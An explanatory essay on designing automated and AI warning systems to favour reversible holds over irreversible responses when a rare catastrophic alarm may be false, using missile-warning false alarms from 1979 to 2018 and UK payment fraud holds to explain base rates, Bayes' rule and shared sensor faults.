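# Designing AI to prefer reversible delay when a catastrophic alarm may be false

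## What a catastrophic alarm asks a system to decide

A catastrophic alarm is a warning that something rare and very harmful may be happening, such as a missile attack or a large fraud. Automated systems raise many of these warnings, and most turn out to be false because the events hardly ever occur. A person or program still has to choose a response, which may be irreversible, before the facts are clear. A system that prefers reversible delay starts with a response it can undo and uses the time to find out whether the alarm is true.

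### A launch and a transfer

Suppose a satellite picks up the infrared glow of a missile leaving its launchpad. In the US procedure that CNN (2018) described, Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear forces, then works out where the missile came from, what type it probably is and what lies in its path. Senior commanders join a conference call to decide whether it threatens the country or its allies. If they decide it does, they bring in the president.

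*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes two checks on an alarm. Human analysts weigh the sensor data against the international situation, and two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, must both confirm the event. These checks have to fit within the missile's flight time, which for Russian land-based missiles is 30 minutes or less, according to The Japan Times (2017). The article also cites an estimate by Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, that the president would have at most 10 minutes to decide.

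Computers already do part of this work, and people interpret the results. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop AI that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence. She distinguishes recognising a launch, which AI may do well, from judging whether the launch is an attack, which takes political and military context that a model may lack.

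In the bank's case, a customer orders a transfer to someone she has never paid before, and the fraud model gives it a high score. The suspected fraud is often an authorised push payment scam, in which a fraudster tricks the customer into sending the money herself. Britain's Faster Payments system moves money almost at once, so the bank has very little time to act unless it delays the payment. Since October 2024 it has been able to do so for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the delay exists so that the bank can contact the customer or a third party such as the police. An unusual payment is a reason to ask questions, but being unusual does not by itself make it suspicious.

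### The four outcomes

In both cases the event is either real or not, and the system either responds or does not. Responding here means firing nuclear missiles back in the missile case and refusing the payment in the bank case.

| | Missile warning | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Real event, response | The country retaliates, though the incoming weapons still land | The customer keeps her money |
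| Real event, no response | The weapons land and may destroy missiles in their silos | The money leaves, and some of it may come back |
| False alarm, response | The country starts a nuclear war | A genuine payment fails, and the customer can usually send it again |
| False alarm, no response | Nothing happens | The payment arrives |

The bank's mistakes are mostly repairable, though less so than they seem. A customer whose genuine payment is late can reclaim the interest and charges that the delay directly caused, but not wider losses, such as the profit on an investment she was too late to make.

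A scam that gets through is harder to repair. The Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the stolen money covered by the rules in the first year of compulsory reimbursement. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) also counts losses outside the rules, such as payments to crypto exchanges, and puts the share at 65%. Even when victims are reimbursed, the sending and receiving firms split the bill, and the fraudster may still have the money.

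In the missile case, the one mistake nobody can repair is a launch by officials who wrongly believe a massive Russian attack is coming. Chambers and colleagues present this as the standard worst case. They judge its probability extremely low, and point out that people caught every past false warning before it reached a presidential decision.

They also worry about the opposite mistake. A president who doubts the assessment might wait, and the enemy might then fire more weapons that an American strike could have destroyed. But the danger of waiting depends greatly on which forces are under threat. Submarines on patrol would survive a first strike, and bombers can move if the warning is long enough. Missiles in silos can do neither, so they create the pressure to fire quickly.

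### The vocabulary, with counts

Scam payments can illustrate the basic terms. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, customers of Britain's largest banking groups reported 30 to 131 scam payments per million sent between January and early October 2024, depending on the bank. This example uses a round 100 per million as the *base rate*, or prior probability, which is how often the event occurs before anyone considers an alarm.

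Suppose the bank now uses a model that flags 90 of the 100 scams and one in every hundred genuine payments. These rates are invented but plausible. With 999,900 genuine payments, the model produces about 10,000 *false alarms*, which are alarms raised when the event is not happening. It also produces 10 *misses*, which are real events that raise no alarm or get no response in time.

Of the roughly 10,090 payments with a flag on them, 90 are scams, or about one in 112. That fraction is the *posterior probability*, the probability that the event is real once the alarm and any other evidence count. It is low even though the alarm is strong evidence. A scam is 90 times as likely as a genuine payment to set the model off, and that figure of 90 is the *likelihood ratio*. (Bayes' rule is the general formula that connects the three quantities.)

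Evidence from outside the alarm also changes the probability that the alarm is true. In 1983, a Soviet system reported five American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack was unlikely to involve only five (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*).

The *threshold* is the score at which the model raises an alarm. Suppose the bank sets it higher, so that the model flags 60 of the scams and one genuine payment in a thousand. False alarms fall to about 1,000, and roughly one flag in 18 is correct, but misses rise from 10 to 40. Unless the scores separate scams from genuine payments perfectly, any threshold will produce false alarms, misses, or both.

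The US military has written the same trade-off into its procedures. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction on missile warning that Hayes obtained under freedom-of-information law. The instruction uses "false report" for an alarm about a launch that did not occur, and "mission failure" for a valid launch that an operator fails to report. The rate of erroneous reports can be adjusted, but the possibility of one "can never be eliminated".

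The tolerance for false reports depends on what the warning is for. Short-range missiles aimed at forces in a region arrive so quickly that regional commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed. Warning of an attack on the United States itself has "little room for error". This difference makes sense because regional warnings mainly serve what the military calls passive defence, such as taking shelter, and a soldier who takes shelter unnecessarily loses a few minutes.

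### Three things that pass for delay

People use "delay" for at least three different things, and a design that mixes them up can fail badly.

A classifier can withhold its verdict, which researchers call *abstaining*. Instead of "scam" or "genuine", it returns an answer such as "cannot tell". This helps only if someone has arranged what happens next. If the payment software lets through everything not labelled "scam", the money is gone in seconds, just as if the classifier had returned "genuine".

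A system can postpone an action. Chambers and colleagues stress that presidents can always do this by declining to order a strike and continuing to gather information. Postponing a strike spares whatever the strike would have destroyed, but it has no effect on missiles already in the air.

A system can also take a temporary protective step, or a *hold*, which keeps later choices open while people gather evidence and can be undone if the alarm is false. A clear historical example is "Positive Control", a procedure for nuclear bombers that President Eisenhower approved in 1958. Burr's *Launch on Warning* (2001) describes how leaders could order the bombers into the air, where they would circle at set points in the Arctic until they were ordered to attack or go home. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, unidentified shapes on radar were enough to send crews towards their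 targets by way of such a point. Launching made the bombers much safer, since they were easy to destroy on the ground, and did not yet commit the country to an attack.

Part of the confusion comes from the bank example, where delaying a transfer also protects the customer. If the transfer is a scam, the transfer itself is the harm, and the bank controls when it happens. A missile-warning centre has no such control over an incoming missile. Waiting alone protects people only when the system can stop the thing that would hurt them. Otherwise, the system also needs to take some protective action during the delay, such as getting the bombers off the runway.

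A hold also needs a *default*, which is what happens if it expires before anyone has decided. The bombers had a good default because they flew home unless told to continue, so a broken radio would not lead to an attack. The default for payments is less clear. Firms asked the Financial Conduct Authority what to do if four days pass and they have the same suspicion but no new information. The regulator answered that delaying a payment does not change the terms on which a firm may refuse it.

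### How reversible, and for how long

Reversibility comes in degrees. An order for a bomber strike is highly reversible because commanders can cancel the strike after ordering it. Reif, Sharp and Bansak list this as an advantage over land- and sea-based missiles in *Pros and Cons of Bombers, Missiles, and Submarines*. But a recall cannot undo accidents that happen while armed aircraft are in the air. In 1968, a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, and contaminated the area with plutonium.

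Freezing an account is only partly reversible. The bank can lift the freeze, but by then the rent may be late or a seller may have found another buyer. Money that has already left the account is harder to recover. For 2025, the FBI lists 3,574 fraud incidents in the United States with losses of $833 million, of which $507 million, or about 61%, was frozen.

The launched missile is at the far end. It has no recall and no self-destruct mechanism.

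Each kind of reversibility also has a time limit, so a system has to consider how long a step can be reversed as well as whether it can be. A circling bomber runs low on fuel, and a payment hold reaches its fourth business day. Stolen money may sit for a while in the account that first received it before the thieves move it through further accounts to make it harder to follow.

The harder a step is to reverse, the more evidence it needs. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, made this point in the late 1950s in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He argued that sending off a bomber with orders to return is a fairly easy decision. Firing a missile is much harder, so it "must wait for much more unambiguous evidence", takes longer, and is less likely to happen at all. A 1960 planning paper for the National Security Council, which Burr reproduces, similarly questioned whether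 the United States should ever fire "irrecallable" missiles based on a warning system alone. The same radar signal could justify launching bombers but fall far short of justifying missiles. A system with several possible responses therefore needs a separate threshold for each.

### When a hold beats both alternatives

The system mainly has to decide when a temporary step is better than both acting on the alarm and dismissing it. A hold is not always the cautious choice. In the payment example, holding everything that the first model flags would catch 90 scams and inconvenience about 10,000 honest customers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the payments and the length of the wait. Dismissing the alarm is better when the posterior probability is tiny and a miss would do little harm. When the event is nearly certain, or the full response is itself easy to reverse, the system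 may as well respond.

Between those extremes, a hold can be the best choice if it can be undone in practice with little loss. The wait also has to bring in evidence that could change the decision, such as a customer's answer to a phone call or a reading from a second sensor. Somebody with the authority to decide has to do so before the time runs out, or the default has to be acceptable. Most important, it has to still be possible to respond when the hold ends.

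A bank that has not yet released the money passes that last test easily. A country with submarines at sea mostly passes it too, as long as its leaders can still reach them. Its silo missiles fail it if a real attack is aimed at them. Bombers once supplied the hold, but they can no longer do so at short notice. The United States took them off alert in 1991, and they now need time to prepare before they can carry nuclear weapons.

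## False attack warnings and how they were caught

In June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines twice in four days because of a faulty computer chip. Other false warnings came from test data, sunlight on clouds, a research rocket and a misunderstood drill. In each case, somebody caught the error by checking the warning against information that the fault had not affected. Calling off the precautions often took longer than catching the error.

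The best-documented cases are American. By 1979 the US warning system centred on the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed satellite and radar data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its backup in Maryland.

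Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the system after the June alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains that the satellites and one type of radar also sent their data straight to all four posts. A duty officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with the data from those sensors.

When a display looked threatening, the posts held a conference call. Duty officers held thousands of *missile display conferences*. A *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started early steps to protect the forces. A *missile attack conference* would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

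### Simulated data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display, showing more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The system also sent the false warning to other command posts.

Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing, which would have been impossible in a real attack of that size. This account comes from a report by Harold Brown, the defence secretary, which Odom forwarded to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown says the conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes, and the State Department's cable to NATO, *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979), gives the same figure. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*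 instead gives eight minutes and says the test data ran for three of them.

Meanwhile, ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

Accounts conflict on whether the nuclear forces reacted too. Brown wrote that they did not go on any higher alert. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews running to their planes, and *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Inter Press Service, 2019) describes a "full alert". Brown's account is probably better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks, in a secret report to a president who could easily have checked it, although he also had an interest in showing that the system was under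 control.

According to the National Security Archive, the simulation was software for testing NORAD's computers, and nobody could explain how it had reached the live display. The Archive therefore calls the usual explanation, that somebody loaded the wrong training tape, a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests and was told there was no money.

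Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had "eliminated" the chance of a repeat. Four months later, test data was again mistaken for real data, on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how a radar computer treated a simulated target as real on 5 March, and how an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly on 6 March. No forces reacted either time. For the second test, the organisers had warned every user 72 hours ahead and kept a voice line open, so everyone involved knew at once what had gone wrong.

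### A faulty chip

The June 1980 alarms started in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent a filler message. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its staff could not see the numbers they were sending.

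The fault first appeared on 28 May. For six seconds SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, while the backup centre's showed 9,000, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter. Officers took it for a glitch and did nothing, though NORAD began to investigate. (Stray 2s do not explain a 9,000, so the chip may not be the whole story.)

False attack warnings recurred early on 3 June 1980. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), gives most of the times in the timeline below. Other details come from Brown's memo and from Hart and Goldwater. All times are Washington time, and the sources differ by a minute or so.

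| Time | On the screens | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC sees 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | SAC phones NORAD, which has detected nothing |
| 02:27 | | SAC sends its alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start engines |
| 02:28–02:29 | SAC's screen is clear | NORAD reports no threat, and SAC has the crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC sees 2,020 land-based missiles | |
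| 02:37 | The Pentagon sees 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 02:39 | Soon afterwards, the Pentagon sees 220 land-based missiles that have already landed | The Pentagon duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | | NORAD judges the information false |
| 02:49 | | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
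| 02:54 | | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:57 | | The conference ends |
| 02:58 | | SAC ends its alert |

Three observations showed that the warning was false: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The warning also reported that 220 missiles had already landed, which should have been a fourth clue because the people reading it were unharmed.

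### How a precaution keeps going

Pacific Command's aircraft took off eleven minutes after NORAD had judged the data false. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts already believed the data were wrong when the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference. He called it to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level triggered standing procedures for protecting the command system, and Pacific Command followed them by launching the aircraft, which stayed in the air for several hours.

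The president's command aircraft near Washington had also prepared for take-off and taxied into position. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the submarine-launched missiles had by then disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold. So a person could interrupt the sequence, at least when the screens happened to clear in time.

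SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of an attack, without waiting for a conference, because bombers on the ground might have only minutes to escape. On 14 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles in a training exercise, and one of the possible flight paths reached Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, records that SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began. Five minutes into the call, officers established that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

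The weakness of this arrangement showed on 6 June. NORAD had restored its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the error and find its source, and had installed a software check to recognise a repeat. The error returned, but the check did not identify it immediately, and SAC's displays showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Two minutes later the crews were again on their way to their aircraft. NORAD said it had no confidence in the displays, and the duty officers ended their conference four minutes after the first false number appeared. SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes.

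SAC probably stayed on alert because the false numbers kept coming for ten of those minutes. It stood down about three minutes after they stopped, which suggests that its staff were waiting for clear screens and did not treat NORAD's verdict as enough. Hart and Goldwater describe a rule for starting the alert but none for ending it. SAC needed only one ambiguous screen to send the crews out, but it seems to have required every screen to be clear before bringing them back.

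A reversible step can last much longer than the doubt that justified it. Each precaution in June could be undone, but somebody had to give the order, and the procedures offered much more guidance on starting precautions than on stopping them. In a false alarm lasting half an hour, the delay in stopping wasted some fuel and kept people awake. Such a delay would matter more if the precaution were expensive or if an adversary were watching.

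The military responded mainly by making the alert harder to start. SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data under most conditions. Budura's paper lists a stricter rule, under which SAC would not change its posture until NORAD confirmed that its own system was reliable or SAC received a report directly from the sensors. NORAD also changed the filler message so it no longer looked like an attack warning, and installed a display of its outgoing messages. These changes reduce false alarms but would slightly delay the alert in a real attack, when the bombers would have little time to spare.

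### Sunlight, a research rocket and a public alert

In the American cases, working sensors exposed a fault later in the warning chain, but on 26 September 1983 the fault was in the sensing itself. Soviet satellites watched the American missile fields from a shallow angle so that a rocket's flame would stand out against dark space. That night, the system registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as one launch and then four more.

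The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Ground radars could not yet check it, because real missiles would not have risen above their horizon for several more minutes. Petrov, the duty officer, thought five missiles were too few for a real attack and reported a malfunction, though he could not yet be certain of it. The radars later detected no missiles. His case is less reassuring than the false alarm of November 1979 because he made his judgement before the physical evidence arrived.

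On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators correctly detected a rocket climbing off the coast of Norway, on a path that a missile from an American submarine could have taken. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. If it had, it would probably have prevented the alarm. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which links a Russian president to the military command, for the first time. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. How close the incident came to disaster is still disputed.

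At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency mistook an exercise for a real attack and sent a warning to phones and broadcasters across the islands. The warning included an instruction to seek shelter and the words "This is not a drill." The military confirmed within minutes that there was no missile, and the agency posted this on social media at 8:20. The correction did not reach phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning. As in June 1980, the people in charge knew the alarm was false long before they were able to call off the response. The agency had a message ready for an attack but none for a false alarm, so staff had to write one and work out whether they were allowed to send it.

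### Did the system work?

Hart and Goldwater wrote of the June 1980 false warnings that "in a real sense the total system worked properly," because people recognised the computer's error and prevented any irrevocable reaction. They called starting the aircraft engines prudent. Senior civilian and military leaders controlled the many steps between getting crews on board and sending them to war. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* uses their findings to reject the claim that false warnings nearly led to war.

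This answers that claim fairly convincingly for the command posts but less so for the White House. According to Brown's memo, the duty officers at the command posts suspected a false alarm from the beginning, since the same boards that carried the false numbers showed that the sensors had found nothing. But in a disputed story that one account dates to 3 June 1980, Brzezinski was about to recommend nuclear retaliation when he learned that the alarm was false.

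If the officers knew almost at once that the warning was false, it is unclear why it took 32 minutes to end the conference. They had a checklist for assessing an attack but seemingly nothing as simple for handling a display that everyone distrusted. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" even after the posts had identified the error. They asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first, and whether any checklist could cover every case, but they did not answer either question.

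The political scientist Scott Sagan is more critical. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the same fault could have had a worse result during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, when nervous officials might have launched the bombers. He also objects to blaming a cheap chip or a careless technician, because this lets an organisation avoid asking why its design allowed so small a fault to matter. The filler message supports this objection, since the chip could imitate an attack only because somebody had decided to test the lines with a blank attack warning.

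GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, called the November and June failures preventable and said that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". Brown privately expressed more concern than the senators had in public. He told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that his confidence in the computers had weakened further, though he still trusted the human safeguards. He also feared that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. That risk is the best defence of SAC's second engine start on 6 June, when its officers had good reason to suspect the same fault.

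Neither side of this argument gives much weight to how the precautions looked from Moscow. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a formal complaint, which Odom dismissed as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, asked in a State Department (1979) memo whether Americans would not also worry if a Soviet false alert had sent a dozen planes into the air. The Press' *Second false 'alert'* (1980) reported that after the 3 June alarm, the Soviet news agency Tass said the world had been "on the brink of a nuclear war" for several minutes. The worry was reasonable, though Tass was surely exaggerating. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and go on alert themselves. An official would say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were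 as good as the American ones.

### Who was telephoned, and what is missing

The best-known story from these years may have been linked to the wrong false alarm. Robert Gates, who worked for Brzezinski and later became defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate and was a minute from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. If this is accurate, a false alarm came much closer to reaching the president than the official reports suggest.

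Gates attributes the false alarm to an exercise tape, which points to November 1979, the date used in the National Security Archive's 2012 history. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980, but an Inter Press Service account with almost identical wording dates it to 9 November 1979.

June looks somewhat more likely. That alarm began at about 2:25 a.m., and a chip inserting 2s among zeros could produce a number like 2,200. The National Security Archive also quotes Odom saying that he listened to the June conference and found it "eerie". But Brzezinski's *Missile Warning Incident* (1980), a note to Carter written just after the June alarm, does not mention any such call. Memory may have merged several nights. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) documents another such night, 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon woke Odom about a missile off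 Oregon that turned out not to exist.

Sources disagree about whether the false warning of 6 June 1980 led to a threat assessment conference. GAO lists one that day, but the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that afternoon, says the incident stayed below that level. The memo is probably right, since Budura's timeline agrees with it.

Nobody outside government can say how many other cases there were. The public did not learn of the false alarm of 28 May 1980 for decades. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978), a memo that the government cleared for release only in 2013, describes a seven-minute threat assessment conference caused by a computer mistake. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by its own computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen guessed that these happened two or three times a year. Far less is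 public about Soviet and Russian alarms.

None of the known cases ended in nuclear war, but this is weak evidence of safety. If each serious false warning had an independent one in ten chance of ending in a nuclear launch, five in a row would still end peacefully 59% of the time. If the chance were one in a hundred, the figure would be 95%. Five peaceful endings are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one, a likelihood ratio that should hardly change anyone's mind. There is also a selection effect, because a false warning that started a nuclear war might have left nobody to record it.

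Because every one of these warnings was false, they provide no evidence of how reliably officers would recognise a real attack. Officers learned to distrust a screen when the sensors disagreed with it, and they were right each time. Hart and Goldwater left open whether they would have recognised a real attack that began with a few contradictory numbers.

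## How likely a rare alarm is to be true

Most alarms about very rare events are false, even when the sensor is excellent. The American record for 1979 and 1980 is detailed enough for a rough estimate of how likely a missile attack alarm is to be true and how much a second sensor helps.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. A probability of one in five is the same as odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

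posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the earlier scam example, the prior odds were 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio was 90. Multiplying them gives odds of 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111, which is a probability of about one in 112.

A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again. But its likelihood ratio has to be conditional on the first piece, because two sensors that go wrong for the same reason provide little more evidence than one.

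### The American record

Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences that the command posts held over 18 months.

| | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on a possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Not all of the 3,703 routine conferences were false alarms, since officers also held one whenever they moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce odd data. The 147 conferences on possible threats are closer to what most people would call an alarm. *Let's go No-LOW* cites the Center for Defense Information's count of 20,784 false indications between 1977 and 1984, of which more than 5% needed a second look. That is about 2,600 a year, almost the same as the yearly rate in the senators' figures.

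The four threat assessment conferences, a rate of 2.67 a year, are the best measure of serious false alarms. Two came from inside the computer system, one from test data in November 1979 and the other from a faulty chip in June 1980. The other two began with real objects that the system misread. In October 1979, a radar mistook an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit for a missile launch, and in March 1980 a Soviet training launch appeared to threaten North America.

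Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and that the system never misses one. In that time it would raise one true alarm and about 2,670 serious false ones, so any given alarm would have about a one in 2,700 chance of being real.

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds of an attack on a given day are about 1 to 365,000. The system raises a serious false alarm on about one peaceful day in 137, so an alarm is about 137 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one. Multiplying the prior odds by 137 gives odds of about 1 to 2,700 that an alarm is real.

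With only four events, the long-run rate of serious false alarms could plausibly be anything from about 0.7 to 6.8 a year, which would put the chance that an alarm is real between one in 700 and one in 6,800. The senators were also investigating because false alarms had become conspicuous, so these 18 months may have been worse than usual. The base rate of attacks is much less certain, because nobody has ever attacked the United States with nuclear missiles.

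### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a second sensor checks the alarm. It always detects a real attack, and it wrongly confirms a false alarm one time in 1,000. Its confirmation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which raises the odds of a real attack from 1:2,670 to about 1:2.7. The probability of a real attack is now about 27%, which is not negligible, though the alarm is still more likely to be false than true.

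This assumes that the two sensors fail independently. If 1% of false alarms instead come from something that triggers both sensors, the second sensor wrongly confirms about 11 false alarms in 1,000, the likelihood ratio drops to 91, and the probability of a real attack falls to about 3%. Improving the second sensor would hardly help. Even if it made no independent errors, the shared fault would keep the probability below 4%.

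The American rule that two physically different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack reduces the risk that one false signal will fool both. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) calls this rule *dual phenomenology*. Sunlight on a cloud can look like the heat of a rocket motor to an infrared satellite, and it might fool a second one too. A radar tracks the object itself, so it would find no missile there.

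Sensors that rely on different physics can still share a fault if their data travel through the same equipment. In 1980, only the satellites and one type of radar, built to detect submarine-launched missiles, sent data to SAC without going through NORAD. An officer at SAC who wanted radar confirmation of a land-based missile attack therefore had to rely on the system that had just produced the false alarms. Hayes finds a similar overlap in the 2011 instruction, where regional and strategic warning share satellites and ground stations. A regional report and a strategic report that agree may therefore both come from the same error.

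The rule also gives little protection when the missile is real but harmless. In March 1980, as with the Norwegian rocket of 1995, there was a real rocket for sensors to detect, and people had to work out where it was going. One of the four serious alarms was of this kind, so until tracking showed the rocket's course, a shared-error rate of one in four would fit the record better than 1%. At that rate, a second sensor's agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 4, and the chance of a real attack is about one in 670.

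Waiting for a second sensor also takes time. The satellites should detect a launch almost at once, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the radars can detect warheads from distant land-based missiles only after the warheads have risen above the curve of the Earth. That takes several minutes. In October 1979, according to the National Security Archive, Odom wondered how to use the "four or five minutes" that seemed to be left before a submarine-launched missile struck.

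Requiring two confirmations also increases misses. If each sensor independently detected 95% of attacks, at least one of the two would miss about one attack in ten.

China may be making a different choice. It has built both infrared satellites and large radars, but Richter and Tom think it probably does not require both to agree before a launch, though they admit outsiders cannot judge this with much confidence. Chinese researchers have published several designs that use machine learning to combine data from many sensors into one assessment. A combined system is less vulnerable to noise in any one sensor and keeps working if one fails, but Richter and Tom worry that operators may no longer be able to tell which sensor detected what. They suggest that separate assessments for each type of sensor would let operators keep checking one type against another.

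In principle, a combined score could account for shared faults just as well as two separate readings do. But its designers would need to know how often the sensors fail together, which is the number they are least likely to have.

### A crisis changes the base rate

The same signals are much more likely to come from a real attack if an attack was already more likely before they appeared. The table compares the calm case with a crisis in which the chance of an attack is 10% a year.

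| Evidence | Calm: one attack per 1,000 years | Crisis: 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.04% | 4% |
| Two sensors that never share a fault | 27% | 97% |
| Two sensors, with a shared fault in 1% of false alarms | 3% | 77% |

The sensors are the same in both columns, and the results differ only because of somebody's opinion of how likely an attack was beforehand, so it matters a great deal whose opinion that is.

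Strategic warning comes mostly from intelligence. The instruction that Hayes analyses defines it as notice that an enemy may be about to start hostilities, which intelligence sources are expected to give minutes, days or longer in advance. Hensley, Caviness and colleagues (2015) argue in *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense* that defending the country requires combining these strategic indications with tactical ones from sensors.

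People often take the base rate into account without giving a figure. Wright notes that low tension between the United States and the Soviet Union made staff sceptical of the November 1979 warning from the beginning. They were right to apply a low base rate. The same habit would make them more likely to believe the same display when tension was high.

The base rate is easy to misjudge in a crisis, and any error changes the estimated chance that an alarm is true. If the real risk is 1% a year and officials believe it is 10%, they will use the 77% in the bottom row when the correct figure is about 25%. They may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a false alarm leads one country to ready its bombers, and its adversary raises its own alert in response. If analysts treat that response as new evidence of hostile intent, the first false alarm will raise the base rate they use to judge the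 next alarm.

False alarms that two sensors confirm do not become rarer when relations get worse. On the figures used here, with the shared fault, one would occur about every 34 years in either calm or crisis. In calm times, officials would probably doubt the warning because of the political situation and look for the fault. In a crisis they would have good reason to believe it, and would usually be correct if their estimate of the base rate is right, but a false alarm would be much harder to recognise.

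The false alarm rate may also rise. Hayes reports that operators in the regional warning system must take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, which guards against sending one by accident. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one, which saves time but removes a check when people are most likely to believe a mistaken report.

### Testing cannot establish very low error rates

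The figure of one wrong confirmation in 1,000 was an assumption, and it would be extremely hard to verify. If a system has passed *n* tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, which makes *p* about 3/*n*.

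Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons who report that an operation has no complications. It works for series of more than about 30 operations. A surgeon with 300 operations and no disasters can be 95% confident only that the disaster rate is no higher than 1%.

By the same rule, we would need 3,000 false alarms with no wrong confirmations to show that a second sensor wrongly confirms fewer than one false alarm in 1,000. At 2.67 serious false alarms a year, that would take more than 1,100 years. The less serious alarms, at about 98 a year, would supply enough cases in about three decades, but only if nobody altered the equipment and the minor alarms resembled the serious ones.

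Sixty years without a missile attack are equally weak evidence about the base rate. They are compatible with a risk of up to 5% a year, which is 50 times the table's figure for calm times.

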